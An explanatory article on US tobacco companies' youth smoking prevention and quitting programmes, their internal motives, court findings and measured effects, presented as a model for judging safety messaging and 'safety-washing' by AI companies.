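# Industry-funded safety messaging: what tobacco's prevention campaigns teach about judging AI companies

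## What is industry-funded safety messaging, and why is tobacco the standard case?

Industry-funded safety messaging is public communication, by or for a company, about the dangers of its product, how to avoid them, or what the company does about them. Examples include a cigarette maker's television advertisement urging teenagers not to smoke and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's account of how it tests a new model before release.

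The American cigarette industry is the standard case of industry-funded safety messaging. Starting in the 1980s, cigarette companies paid for booklets, school lessons, shop signs and television advertisements against youth smoking. Company documents released in lawsuits suggest that the campaigns were mainly meant to serve the industry's image and political interests, and independent researchers found that they reduced smoking little or not at all. Public-health researchers have since compared other industries with tobacco. The same comparison now comes up for AI companies, which publish a good deal about the risks of their own products.

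### Terms

A prevention campaign is a type of safety messaging that uses advertising, lessons or retailer materials meant to stop people, usually the young, from taking up or misusing a product. Reputation management is activity meant to improve what the public, courts or lawmakers think of a company, whether or not it also reduces harm.

Safety messaging and reputation management can each occur without the other. In 1999 Philip Morris, the leading US cigarette maker, began a programme known internally as PM21. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* (Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2012) describes how the company bought advertisements about its gifts to the arts and to charities working on homelessness and domestic abuse. Confidential papers gave the aim as an effort to "change the public's perception of Philip Morris". The advertisements promoted the company's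 reputation and had no safety content. A year later the company sent textbook covers to schools across the country, printed with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke" and the name Philip Morris. The slogan was part of a prevention campaign, but the name also advertised the company, and some schools objected for that reason.

A party has a conflict of interest when its financial interest could pull against the duty it claims to serve. People with such a conflict may still act honestly. Cigarette makers that campaigned against youth smoking had an acute conflict. Nearly nine in ten adult smokers in the United States had started by age 18, according to Lantz's *Youth Smoking Prevention Policy*, a review for the National Academies. A campaign that kept every teenager from starting would have lost the companies most of their future business.

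Safety-washing means giving the impression that a company reduces risk more than it does, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The term follows the pattern of "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined for businesses that made profitable but ineffective gestures towards the environment. A common example is a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels to help the environment, which also lowers its laundry costs. Critics of the meat and egg trade later used the term "humanewashing" for practices such as putting a picture of a rustic farm on products from an industrial one.

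*Beware safety-washing*, an essay posted on two online forums where people discuss AI risk, applied the idea to AI, and its author acknowledged a similar earlier post. The essay uses the term for companies that mislead people into thinking a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority, when it is not. A company might choose whichever conception of safety is convenient, or publicise a safety team but give it little power. The author mainly worries that people will relax too early and that a company already credited with safety will have less reason to work on it.

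The word "misleading" suggests an intent to deceive, but the essay also summarises a classification of "ethics washers" that ranges from people who act in ignorance to people who lie brazenly. The broader sense, which leaves intent aside, is easier to apply because outsiders can compare a claim with a result but can rarely see what a company's staff believed.

### Motive and effect

A company's motive for running a campaign is a separate question from the campaign's effect. Memos, budgets and timing are evidence of motive, while surveys and experiments are evidence of effect. The table gives schematic examples of the four combinations of motive and effect.

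| | The campaign reduces harm | The campaign does not reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| **It helps the company** | A manufacturer advertises child car seats, parents buy more of them, and fewer children die in crashes. | Parents and legislators admire a cigarette maker's advertisement, and teenagers smoke as before. |
| **It does not help the company** | A legal settlement obliges cigarette makers to fund advertisements that attack their own marketing, and fewer teenagers start. | Schools refuse a cigarette maker's book covers as disguised advertising, and smoking does not change. |

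Neither a memo about the company's image nor the sincerity of the staff who ran a campaign proves whether it worked. The right-hand column also groups campaigns that may leave harm unchanged with campaigns that may increase it.

Safety-washing has no cell of its own because it depends on the gap between what people believe a campaign achieves and what it actually achieves. Suppose that 100 teenagers in a town would start smoking in a given year, and a company's campaign stops 2 of them. If the company claims 2, it is not safety-washing, even if the advertisements also win it good press and make lawmakers more sympathetic. The town is better off, whatever the company's motive. But if lawmakers come to think that the company has the problem in hand, they believe the campaign achieves more than it does. If they then shelve a tax rise that would have stopped 10, the town ends up with 8 more smokers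 than it would have had without the campaign. Whether a self-interested campaign is worth having therefore depends partly on what other measures it displaces.

### From the Plaza Hotel to the racketeering judgment

By the end of 1953, studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer had reached the popular press. The heads of every major American cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a response. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to 14 December and PBS's *A Council of War* to 15 December, probably because, as Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* reports, the executives conferred on the 14th and saw the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton the next day. In a memo on 24 December, the firm wrote of "a serious problem of public relations". According to TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, it proposed a research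 group whose public relations purpose was to show the industry's concern for the public. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and Hill & Knowlton ran it.

The committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. *Jan. 4, 1954*, a paper in the industry archive at the University of California, San Francisco, reproduces the text and its list of sponsors. The 14 companies and trade associations that signed it called public health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" in their business. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products did not harm health. They also promised to fund research under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" and an advisory board with no stake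 in the industry.

The Frank Statement was safety messaging, since it concerned a danger and what the sellers would do about it, but it was not a prevention campaign, because its sponsors didn't ask anyone to avoid cigarettes. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, introduced that kind of message in the 1980s, as public anger over cigarette marketing grew. *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults*, a Surgeon General's report (U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, 2012), gives the fullest official account.

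In 1984 the Institute joined the National Association of State Boards of Education to distribute *Helping Youth Decide*, a booklet about how parents and children talk and make decisions. The booklet acknowledged that young people should not smoke but gave no specific advice on how to prevent it. The education association withdrew in 1988 after disputes over content. After that, the Institute set up a replacement called the Family C.O.U.R.S.E. Consortium, which it presented as a non-profit body of educators and youth workers. The consortium fits the usual definition of a front group, an organisation that appears independent but that an interested company creates, funds or directs.

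In November 1998, the attorneys general of 46 states reached the Master Settlement Agreement with the cigarette companies, which agreed to compensate the states for what their Medicaid programmes, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had spent on illnesses caused by smoking. The agreement also restricted marketing. *Harmful Marketing* (Westling, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) lists its bans on advertising aimed at people under 18, on cartoon characters, and on billboard and public transit advertisements, along with limits on brand names on merchandise. The settlement established the American Legacy Foundation, an independent body that launched a national anti-smoking campaign called "truth". The state lawsuits also led the Tobacco Institute to dissolve in 1998.

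Litigation and the settlement also opened the companies' files. Outsiders could read millions of internal letters, plans, budgets and presentations, including what executives had written to one another about their youth programmes. Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz published an influential study of these documents in 2002. According to UCSF (2002), they concluded that the programmes hurt efforts against smoking more than they helped, and that the industry should neither run nor directly fund such work.

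The federal government had meanwhile brought a civil suit against the manufacturers under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote to fight organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler found them liable on 17 August 2006, in an opinion that runs to 1,682 pages according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) reports that she made more than 4,000 findings of fact after a nine-month trial and held that the government had proved an illegal racketeering enterprise by "overwhelming evidence".

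Kessler also ordered the companies to keep disclosing documents from smoking litigation for 15 years and disbanded several trade and research associations, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. In May 2009, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability and left almost all the remedies in place, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The companies had to publish corrective statements on the subjects they had misled the public about, which ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. Tobacco Control Laws reports that nearly 200,000 stores also had to display the statements from October 2023 to June 2025, after 16 years of argument over signs in shops.

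### The campaigns

Responsibility for the industry's youth programmes moved from the Tobacco Institute to individual companies. These were the main programmes.

| Campaign | Sponsor | Dates | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Helping Youth Decide* | Tobacco Institute, with the state education boards' association until 1988 | From 1984 | Booklet for families |
| *Tobacco: Helping Youth Say No* | Tobacco Institute | In circulation by 1992 | Booklet for families |
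| "It's the Law" | Tobacco Institute; Philip Morris from 1994 | From 1990 | Decals, buttons and leaflets for shops |
| "We Card" | Coalition for Responsible Tobacco Retailing, an industry creation with backing from Brown & Williamson, R.J. Reynolds and U.S. Tobacco | From 1995 | Shop signs, age calendars and staff training |
| LifeSkills Training | Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson, as promoters of an existing course | From 1998 | School lessons |
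| "Think. Don't Smoke" | Philip Morris | 1998–2002 | Television and magazine advertisements for ages 10 to 14 |
| "Talk. They'll Listen" | Philip Morris | 1999–2006 | Television advertisements for parents |
| "Tobacco Is Whacko If You're a Teen" | Lorillard | 1999–2004 | Youth magazines and cable television |

A Philip Morris witness in the federal racketeering case testified that the company's youth smoking prevention department had spent $657 million from 1998 to 2004, and Lorillard put its own total at more than $80 million by 2010. By comparison, the major US cigarette companies together spent $15.1 billion on marketing in 2003 alone, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services. The prevention advertisements varied in style, but Lantz found the same core message in both "Think. Don't Smoke" and "Tobacco Is Whacko", that smoking is for adults, not children.

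### Why tobacco is so informative

Researchers can compare the stated aims of tobacco companies' prevention campaigns with the companies' private aims and the campaigns' measured effects. For most corporate safety messages, the only evidence is the company's stated purpose, which critics may doubt, and nobody measures the result. The tobacco companies stated their aims in advertisements and sworn testimony, and their internal documents record the private ones. Independent studies measured the effects with the help of large school surveys that asked teenagers about their smoking and their intentions. Researchers could also compare the companies' advertisements with those that state health programmes and the American Legacy Foundation ran in the same years.

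Research on soda companies shows why the documents matter. Dorfman and colleagues examined campaigns by PepsiCo and Coca-Cola and saw tactics familiar from tobacco, such as advice that put the burden of staying healthy on the customer. They suspected that the companies wanted to prevent regulation, but they had "no cache of internal soda industry documents" to search for such a motive, so they had to infer it from the resemblance to tobacco's campaigns.

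Tobacco's record has its own bias, however. The files are public because states and the federal government sued the companies, and governments don't choose such targets at random. The best-documented industry is therefore likely to be one of the worst, so its conduct is weak evidence of how an average company behaves. Cigarettes are also unusual because they have no safe use. A cigarette maker loses a customer if it persuades a teenager never to smoke, while a company whose product can be used safely can teach people to do so and still make the sale.

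## What did the tobacco companies' own documents say the campaigns were for?

In their internal papers, tobacco executives discussed the youth programmes mainly as a way to prevent new laws and improve the companies' reputation. In some papers they also mentioned the aim of reducing youth smoking, and company witnesses put that aim first when they testified in court. Most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who searched the online archive of these papers for a programme's name, followed up the people and phrases they found, and pieced together the programme's history.

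### Laws as the measure of success

*Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs* (Landman, Ling and Glantz, 2002) examined nearly 500 documents and concluded that the industry began its programmes to forestall legislation. The clearest support is a 1991 document in which Philip Morris set out how it would judge a youth programme. Youth Today's *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs* (2002) gives two of the criteria, both of which a programme could meet without preventing any teenager from smoking: fewer bills, proposed or enacted, that limited or banned the company's sales, and the "passage of legislation favorable to the industry".

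The Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the programmes. Lobbyists could report whether a booklet had helped them with a legislator, but they had no way to know whether it had kept anyone from smoking. Landman and colleagues found no industry study of that question.

The programmes presented smoking as a choice for adults and left out the health dangers and the influence of advertising. According to UCSF, the researchers concluded that the industry used the "adult choice" theme to delay regulation. If the problem is that children make an adult decision too early, the obvious remedies are age checks in shops and talks with parents, while taxes and advertising limits look like interference with adults' legitimate choice.

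Two executives were blunter about the campaigns' purpose. In 1979 the executive vice president of the Tobacco Institute recommended a "pre-adult education" programme and described the objective as a "media event" that "promises a lot but produces little". In 1995 Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris wrote that if the companies did not take the initiative on youth smoking, "the government and the antis will take it away from us". Both remarks appear in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Master Settlement Agreement Provisions Relating to Cigarette Company "Anti-Youth-Smoking" Efforts*. The Campaign opposes the industry and left some words out of the 1979 remark, so that remark deserves less weight than the 1991 criteria.

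The timing and location of some campaigns also suggest that they were meant to prevent regulation. Westling and colleagues describe one, supposedly for parents, that the industry introduced in states that were considering limits on marketing to the young. The industry collected endorsements from physicians and legislators and used the campaign to reassure politicians that regulation was unnecessary. *Attempts to undermine tobacco control*, a study of Latin America, found a similar approach there from the early 1990s and lists education and health ministries among the companies' partners.

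### "We Card"

The Tobacco Institute created "We Card" in 1995 to help shops refuse to sell cigarettes to minors. Apollonio and Malone (2010) reconstructed its history in *The "We Card" Program*. They screened more than 30,000 documents on youth programmes, used about 200 that concerned We Card, and checked reported contacts with officials against public records where they could.

The Coalition for Responsible Tobacco Retailing ran the programme and looked like an alliance of retailers and other businesses. When a tobacco company's government relations office asked in 1996 who funded the coalition, its director replied that most of the money came from the Tobacco Institute and that this was "not something that I advertise".

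In its first year the coalition worked mainly on getting press coverage and recruiting state agencies as supporters. It supplied testimonials about shopkeepers' success with We Card, some dated before the programme began. Spending was $9.5 million in 1996 and more than $20 million for the three years to 1997. By then the coalition's publicity was almost entirely about how many kits it had sent out, each containing window decals, calendars and trays for small change. State totals ranged from 640 in Alaska to nearly 20,000 in Florida.

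The number of kits is a measure of reach, meaning activity or exposure. An outcome measure, such as the share of shops that sold cigarettes to minors, would have shown whether the kits changed anything.

The coalition also counted endorsements. Three governors supported We Card in 1997. In 1998, nine governors and five state attorneys general supported it, as did 18 state agencies by the coalition's count. Federal rules required states to enforce their bans on sales to minors, and some agencies promoted We Card as a way to comply. Police officers delivered the kits to shops. In Colorado, a retailer who had completed the training gained a legal defence if the shop later sold to a minor.

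The police mattered because they ran stings, sending minors into shops to try to buy cigarettes. In a confidential 1996 report, the coalition expressed strong concern about stings and suggested using We Card to show officers how hard it is for clerks to check ages. It cited the head of a chain of shops who presented We Card to city councils and legislators at every opportunity. He knew of no stings on his shops and attributed this to his company's involvement with officials. Other retailers, when caught selling to minors, pointed to We Card as proof that the sale was a one-time lapse.

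The industry also used We Card to oppose new laws. In 1997 the Tobacco Institute praised the programme for helping states pass "reasonable" laws on youth access, and its examples included state laws that overrode stronger local ones. In its training plan for 1999, the coalition noted with approval that retail executives cited the training as "evidence that further restrictions and taxes aren't necessary".

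By 1999 outsiders were asking whether We Card worked. The coalition cited evidence from five states: two testimonials, a study of requests for identification with no stated sample size, a survey of what retailers knew, and a comparison of violations in two successive years. It then set out to make an "incontrovertible case" that its training reduced underage sales, so someone there had recognised that the existing evidence fell short. But it continued to report training sessions, kits, billboards and endorsements.

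Philip Morris did carefully test how We Card affected its image. Advertising research in 2000 found that the commercials were "an extremely positive influence on attitudes" towards the industry. They also made viewers less receptive to the American Legacy Foundation's "truth" advertisements, which attacked the cigarette companies.

California shows how We Card could get in the way of a government programme. The state required shops to post a sign with a telephone number for reporting sellers who failed to check identification. In 2003 the attorney general's office threatened to sue the coalition because its materials misstated the law and probably encouraged shops to break it. The coalition corrected the materials. Five years later, three quarters of California retailers displayed We Card signs, but only half complied with the state's sign law. Apollonio and Malone take this as evidence that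 We Card undermined the law, although some shops might have ignored the law even without We Card.

They also conclude that the industry did not design We Card to reduce sales to minors. The documents clearly show that publicity came first. They are less clear about whether anyone also hoped to reduce sales, since training clerks to check ages is a sensible way to try. By 2004 the companies required shops to take the training and display the materials to receive promotional payments. This gave shops a strong reason to put up the signs but a much weaker one to turn teenagers away, because the usual penalty for selling to a minor was a letter and the worst was a short suspension of promotions.

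### Life Skills Training

Life Skills Training is a harder case because the industry did not invent it. Gilbert Botvin of Cornell University developed the school course, and the National Institutes of Health paid for early tests of it. In 1997 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) named it one of two school programmes with evidence of reducing tobacco use. Mandel, Bialous and Glantz used industry documents in *Avoiding "Truth"* (2006) to find out why two cigarette makers paid for the course.

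In 1998 a proposed national settlement of the lawsuits against the industry collapsed, and the major companies formed a task force on youth smoking. Its members agreed that cigarette advertising was not a significant influence on children, a view few public-health experts shared. Their stated objective was to find joint projects to reduce teenage tobacco use. In July the task force described Life Skills Training as "the vehicle that meets and exceeds all of our objectives".

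A 1999 Philip Morris presentation gives another reason for the choice. It listed the company's low credibility as a problem and proposed to solve it by changing how people thought about youth smoking. The company wanted to shift attention from what it called the "medical model" to "positive youth development". By "medical model" it meant campaigns such as California's, which told the public how cigarette companies behaved. Public-health workers call these campaigns countermarketing, because they attack how companies sell a product. Positive youth development teaches children confidence and good decision-making, and a tobacco company can present itself as a partner in that work.

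Life Skills Training, the course the companies backed, suited this plan. Only three of its 12 units dealt mainly with tobacco. One of those covered advertising, but it was split between tobacco and alcohol and did not mention the industry's history of marketing to the young. The CDC's other recommended course, Project Towards No Tobacco Use, was entirely about tobacco and cost $16 per student a year, compared with $42 for Life Skills Training.

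The task force proposed a budget of about $10 million, including $5.8 million for influencing decision-makers and $3.3 million for training teachers. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard declined to pay. Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson went ahead and hired APCO, a public relations firm, in January 1999. APCO had offered to expand use of the course, measure its effects, and protect it from "possible adverse reactions to tobacco industry sponsorship".

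The industry's role was often hard to see. In May 1999 West Virginia's superintendent of schools accepted money to run the course across the state and told teachers only that "special funds" had become available. The funders' names and the total, $4.5 million over three years, became public at a press conference in June. While still superintendent, he also became the paid chair of an advisory board for the project. Elsewhere, APCO did not invite proposals from schools that had expressed concern about tobacco money. When Philip Morris bought a magazine advertisement for the course in 2000, it planned to leave its name out.

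The companies did pay for an evaluation of the course, by a firm called Interactive. It followed a national sample of 1,985 pupils in 24 states, 2,452 pupils in West Virginia and a control group of 547 who did not take the course. After the first year, more of the pupils who had taken the course were smoking than at the start. Interactive pointed out that children smoke more as they get older. A control group is meant to account for this, but Interactive did not report the comparison, on the grounds that the control pupils came from different backgrounds. An appendix put recent smoking at 7% in the national sample and 6% in the control group, a gap that chance could easily explain. By the second report, in September 2001, recent smoking had reached 12% in the national sample and 11% in West Virginia. Interactive again left out the control group and said it needed a third year of data to draw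 conclusions.

In December 2001, without waiting for the third year, APCO announced grants for a fourth year at existing sites, which schools had to match dollar for dollar. Philip Morris later reported spending more than $26 million on the course between 1999 and 2004. Mandel and colleagues could not find a third report, and they argue that the continued funding casts doubt on the companies' commitment to reducing youth smoking.

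This part of their argument is weaker than the rest. The evaluation had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the course had worked. A sincere funder might reasonably have trusted the CDC's recommendation over two inconclusive reports. The planning papers are better evidence of motive, because they show why the course appealed to the companies before any results came in. Philip Morris also hoped states would pay for the course, Life Skills Training, from their share of the 1998 settlement with the industry. States could not then spend that money on campaigns against the companies.

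### The companies' own account

When Philip Morris launched its "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements in 1998, Ellen Merlo said the company wanted to reverse a recent rise in youth smoking. "We feel strongly kids shouldn't smoke," she said, as quoted in California Healthline's *PHILIP MORRIS*. The company later fairly criticised the states for not using settlement money to prevent youth smoking. California Healthline's *Philip Morris Criticizes States for Failing to Use Tobacco Settlement Funds* reports that the company cited a study in which only 5% of the money had gone to anti-smoking campaigns.

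Carolyn Levy, a psychologist, gave the fullest defence. She had worked at Philip Morris for more than 20 years, much of that time in consumer research, before she took charge of its new Youth Smoking Prevention department in 1998. In the federal racketeering case, government lawyers drafted questions and answers for her, and she corrected the answers. The US Department of Justice's *Written Direct Examination of Carolyn Levy* includes both the draft answers and her corrections.

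The lawyers showed Levy a slide from a company sales meeting that listed "Protecting our business" under the heading "Rationale". She agreed that this was one reason for the programmes, but pointed out that the slide also listed "Fulfilling our mission" and "Being responsible", and she called the mission the primary reason. She said the presenter needed to show sales staff how the work served the company's long-term interests. She also acknowledged that pending bills and lawsuits might have influenced the decision to set up the department. Some of the bills would have fined the company if youth smoking did not fall by set amounts.

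Levy confirmed that her department never tested whether its advertisements reduced youth smoking. She said it could not have done so because too many other campaigns were running at the same time. That is a real difficulty once a national campaign is on the air, but much less of one beforehand, when researchers can show an advertisement to some children and not to others. Levy agreed that such a study was possible in theory, but said she knew of no organisation that ran one before broadcasting. The company did test, without control groups, whether children understood its advertisements and, by her account, whether the advertisements changed their intentions to smoke.

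In another lawsuit, Levy said that the company wanted to help children never to start smoking. When a lawyer asked whether "never" meant never at all or only until they turned 18, she said she meant until they were adults and could choose freely. Health agencies want people never to start at all, but the difference between the two aims may be smaller than it seems. Most smokers start in their teens, so a programme that kept teenagers from smoking until 18 would probably keep many of them from ever starting. But the company's aim also shaped its message, since an advertisement that calls smoking an adult choice implies to a 17-year-old that smoking will soon be acceptable.

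Other witnesses argued that the companies had a business reason to want less youth smoking. A chemist at R.J. Reynolds testified that each illegal sale to a minor made it harder to market to adults, because regulators responded with new restrictions. That is plausible, but teenagers were also the companies' future customers. In a 1981 report, which OxySuisse's *Key tobacco industry documents related to youth smoking* reproduces, Philip Morris wrote that "Today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer". A company in that position gains most from a programme that satisfies regulators without reducing the number of future smokers.

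### Judge Kessler's finding

Judge Kessler weighed both accounts in the racketeering case. In her 2006 opinion, as quoted by the American Lung Association, she found that the companies' "youth smoking prevention programs are not designed to effectively prevent youth smoking". Her finding is about how the companies designed the programmes, so it would hold even if some of the staff were sincere. It also does not depend on measurements of teenage smoking, which independent researchers made separately. The finding has a strength that the document studies lack, because the companies' lawyers had the chance to challenge the evidence and call their own witnesses.

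Kessler also concluded that the companies were reasonably likely to break the racketeering law again, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The corrective statements she ordered them to publish covered addiction, second-hand smoke, "low tar" cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine and the dangers of smoking, but not the youth programmes.

### QuitAssist

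By the time of the judgment, Philip Morris said it had changed. A new chief executive had taken over in late 1997 and committed the company to being "responsible, effective, and respected". QuitAssist, its service for adults who wanted to stop smoking, is a useful test of that claim because it put the company's new mission in direct conflict with its sales. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017) traces the service's development through 330 documents from 1998 to 2005.

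In 2002 Philip Morris set up a team to explore how it could help smokers who wanted to quit. The team reviewed methods of quitting and commissioned 24 focus groups. One plan it considered combined a website with telephone counselling and letters to smokers on the company's mailing list, at an estimated cost of $54.8 million for the first year. The consultants Bain and Company suggested adding a $25 coupon for approved quitting aids, for another $11 million a year, and thought the coupon could raise quit rates more than any other option.

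The team also limited its role, which was "not to convince adult smokers that they should quit" but to support those who had already decided to quit. It struggled to explain why a cigarette company would do even that. It tested six explanations on focus groups, including one about sustaining "the viability of our business", and adopted none.

The QuitAssist service that opened in September 2004 consisted of a printed guide and a website with links to other organisations' advice and short accounts from people who had quit. It offered no counselling or coupon, and Philip Morris sent no letters to the 20 million smokers in its database. The company spent $17 million on QuitAssist in 2003 and 2004, compared with $8.3 billion on marketing in 2003 alone. It also gave Duke University $15 million for a research centre on quitting. Researchers there began two studies of QuitAssist, but McDaniel and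 colleagues could find no published results. Independent studies suggested that the service did not help smokers quit and that its advertisements may have made quitting less likely.

McDaniel and colleagues do not think QuitAssist began as an empty gesture, because the team behind it had done too much serious work. They suggest that plans often shrink as organisations run into obstacles, and one obstacle was that health groups did not want to work with a tobacco company. The American Lung Association had already refused to let a treatment centre use its course for teenage smokers with Philip Morris's money. But the company did not need a partner to write to its own customers, whose addresses it already used to sell cigarettes.

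The papers on that treatment centre, the Caron Foundation, show how hard it can be to infer a motive from documents, because they are consistent with both sincerity and calculation. Levy had approved the Lung Association's course, even though it said more about cigarette advertising aimed at the young than the alternatives did. After the Association withdrew it, she apparently raised concerns about how such courses portrayed the industry. Caron offered to remove critical passages from one replacement. Levy replied that she did not want to change any course and that her "sole objective" was to find one that worked. The company then paid for a course that at the time contained no criticism of the industry.

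### How far to trust the documents

The archive is incomplete. McDaniel and colleagues note that companies may have destroyed or hidden some papers and that lawyers may never have obtained others. According to Levy's testimony, she proposed testing whether rats suffer nicotine withdrawal in 1977. Her supervisor wrote that if they did, "we will want to bury it", and he kept the memo to two copies. Levy testified that the laboratory's record-keeping rules would have made burying the result impossible. The companies probably destroyed some of the most damaging papers, but lawyers suing the industry had little reason to request papers that showed genuine concern for teenagers. The archive could therefore make the companies look better or worse than they were.

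Researchers then select again from the available documents. Apollonio and Malone used about 200 out of more than 30,000, and readers have to trust that the rest would not support a different conclusion. The four studies are also less independent of one another than they might seem. Stanton Glantz co-wrote two of them and Ruth Malone co-wrote the other two. Both worked at the University of California, San Francisco, and Anne Landman worked for the American Lung Association of Colorado. All three wanted less smoking and distrusted the industry. Readers can easily check the quotations because the documents are online, but it is harder to check the researchers' judgement about which documents matter.

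People also write for an audience. A manager who wants money for a youth programme will tell colleagues that it is good for business, even if she cares more about the children. A witness facing a judge has an incentive to stress the children instead. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 article on tobacco and other industries, states as fact that the real purpose of the youth programmes was to fight regulation. The documents show that this was a leading purpose, but they cannot show that it was the only one for everybody involved.

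The companies' choices about what to measure are harder to explain away than what their managers wrote. Philip Morris paid for research on how We Card commercials affected its reputation. When the government's lawyers asked Levy whether the company had ever evaluated the programme's effect on underage smoking or minors' access to cigarettes, she could not recall that it had.

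## Did the tobacco companies' campaigns reduce smoking?

None of the main studies by outside researchers found that tobacco companies' prevention advertisements reduced teenage smoking. Two found that teenagers who had seen the advertisements thought better of the companies. Some researchers concluded that the advertisements led teenagers to smoke, but the evidence for that is weaker.

Most of the research concerns Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign. The company planned to spend about $100 million on youth smoking prevention in the first year, mostly on advertising, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The campaign overlapped in time with the American Legacy Foundation's "truth" campaign, so researchers could ask the same teenagers about both.

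The Philip Morris and "truth" campaigns differed in sponsor, message and tone, so a better result for "truth" cannot show which of these differences mattered. Philip Morris's advertisements showed teenagers who had decided not to smoke and explained their reasons. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Philip Morris campaign against teen smoking backfires, study finds* describes one in which a girl turns down a cigarette and goes on to earn a black belt in karate. In a "truth" advertisement, teenagers drag body bags in front of a cigarette company's office and hold posters stating that tobacco kills 1,200 people a day.

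### Two telephone surveys

Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to the truth*, compared the campaigns using two national telephone surveys, one just before "truth" began in February 2000 and one later that year. Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002) write in *Getting to the Truth*, a separate report for the foundation, that interviewers reached 3,439 people aged 12 to 17 in the first survey and 6,233 in the second, with a response rate of about 52% each time.

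In the second survey, 75% of these teenagers recalled at least one "truth" advertisement and 66% recalled one from "Think. Don't Smoke", so the Philip Morris campaign was widely seen. "Truth" appealed about equally to smokers and non-smokers, but "Think. Don't Smoke" appealed less to teenagers who smoked or had not firmly ruled out smoking than to others.

The journal article covered attitudes and intentions. Teenagers who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco views. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally did not, and were more likely to be open to smoking. Farrelly and colleagues concluded that the Philip Morris campaign had "a counterproductive influence".

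Surveys of this kind cannot establish whether the advertisements influenced teenagers. The interviewers asked about advertisements and smoking in the same call, and a teenager who is already curious about cigarettes may pay more attention to advertisements about them. The first survey also took place a year after "Think. Don't Smoke" began airing, so it provided a baseline only for "truth."

Cheryl Healton, the foundation's president, who co-wrote the article, called on Philip Morris to withdraw the advertisements immediately. Howard Willard, who ran youth smoking prevention at the company, replied that teenage smoking was falling. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, he cited a government survey showing that 28.5% of high-school students had smoked in the previous month, down from 36.4% five years earlier, and called the company's advertisements "one of a number of factors". But cigarette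 prices also rose in those years, the 1998 settlement restricted marketing, and "truth" began, so the national trend cannot show whether Philip Morris's advertisements or "truth" contributed to the fall.

### Television ratings in 75 markets

Television ratings measure how much advertising was available to viewers in an area, without relying on what they remember. *Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company-Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising on Youth Smoking-Related Beliefs* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) combined ratings from 75 US media markets with national school surveys of 103,172 pupils from 1999 to 2002. It adjusted for differences between pupils and regions, for tobacco policy, and for other anti-smoking advertising on television.

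The companies' advertisements for young people had little relation to what pupils believed, intended or did. The results for advertisements aimed at parents were worse. Among pupils in grades 10 and 12 (mostly aged 15 to 18), each additional viewing in the previous four months was associated with a weaker belief that smoking is harmful, more approval of smoking and a stronger intention to smoke. It was also associated with higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days, with an odds ratio of 1.12 and a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.04 to 1.19.

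The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the number by which those odds are multiplied. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of pupils in a market smoked in the past month:

- The odds of smoking are 25 to 75, or about 0.333.
- Multiplying by 1.12 gives odds of about 0.373.
- Dividing 0.373 by 1.373 (the odds plus one) turns the odds back into a share, about 27.2%.

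One extra viewing would therefore be associated with about two more recent smokers per hundred pupils. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 25.7% to 28.4%.

That figure is for a single viewing. If the same ratio applied to each of four extra viewings, the share would rise from 25% to about 34%. Four advertisements telling parents to talk to their children are unlikely to raise teenage smoking by more than a third. It seems likelier that markets with higher ratings for these advertisements also differed in some way the researchers had not measured, such as what families watched.

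Ratings also describe a whole market, so they cannot show whether the pupils who smoked were the ones who saw the advertisements. Wakefield and colleagues looked at two types of advertisement and several outcomes, which made a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

Some evidence suggests that the method can detect a helpful campaign. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids points to a 2005 study that used the same approach and found that pupils exposed to more state-sponsored anti-smoking advertising were more likely to see smoking as harmful. If ratings studies always made such advertising look bad, the state campaigns should have looked bad too. However, that comparison would not have revealed a bias that affected only advertisements for parents.

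### Following the same pupils for two years

Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, surveyed the same pupils in 2000, 2001 and 2002, so they could see which of the pupils who did not smoke at the start later took it up. The survey began with 34,740 pupils in grades 6 to 12, from 83 schools in seven communities, and 16,327 of them (47%) completed all three rounds. Pupils who smoked were more likely to drop out, so the researchers gave extra weight to the remaining pupils who resembled the dropouts.

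The survey was originally part of an experiment on "truth". Researchers matched communities and randomly chose which would receive more of the campaign's advertising. In two communities, they raised the amount to between 100% and 120% of the national average. Smoking and related outcomes did not differ significantly between communities. This is weak evidence against "truth", since there were only seven communities and pupils in the two with extra advertising were only slightly more aware of the campaign than pupils elsewhere. However, the study's favourable results for "truth" come from a different analysis, without random assignment.

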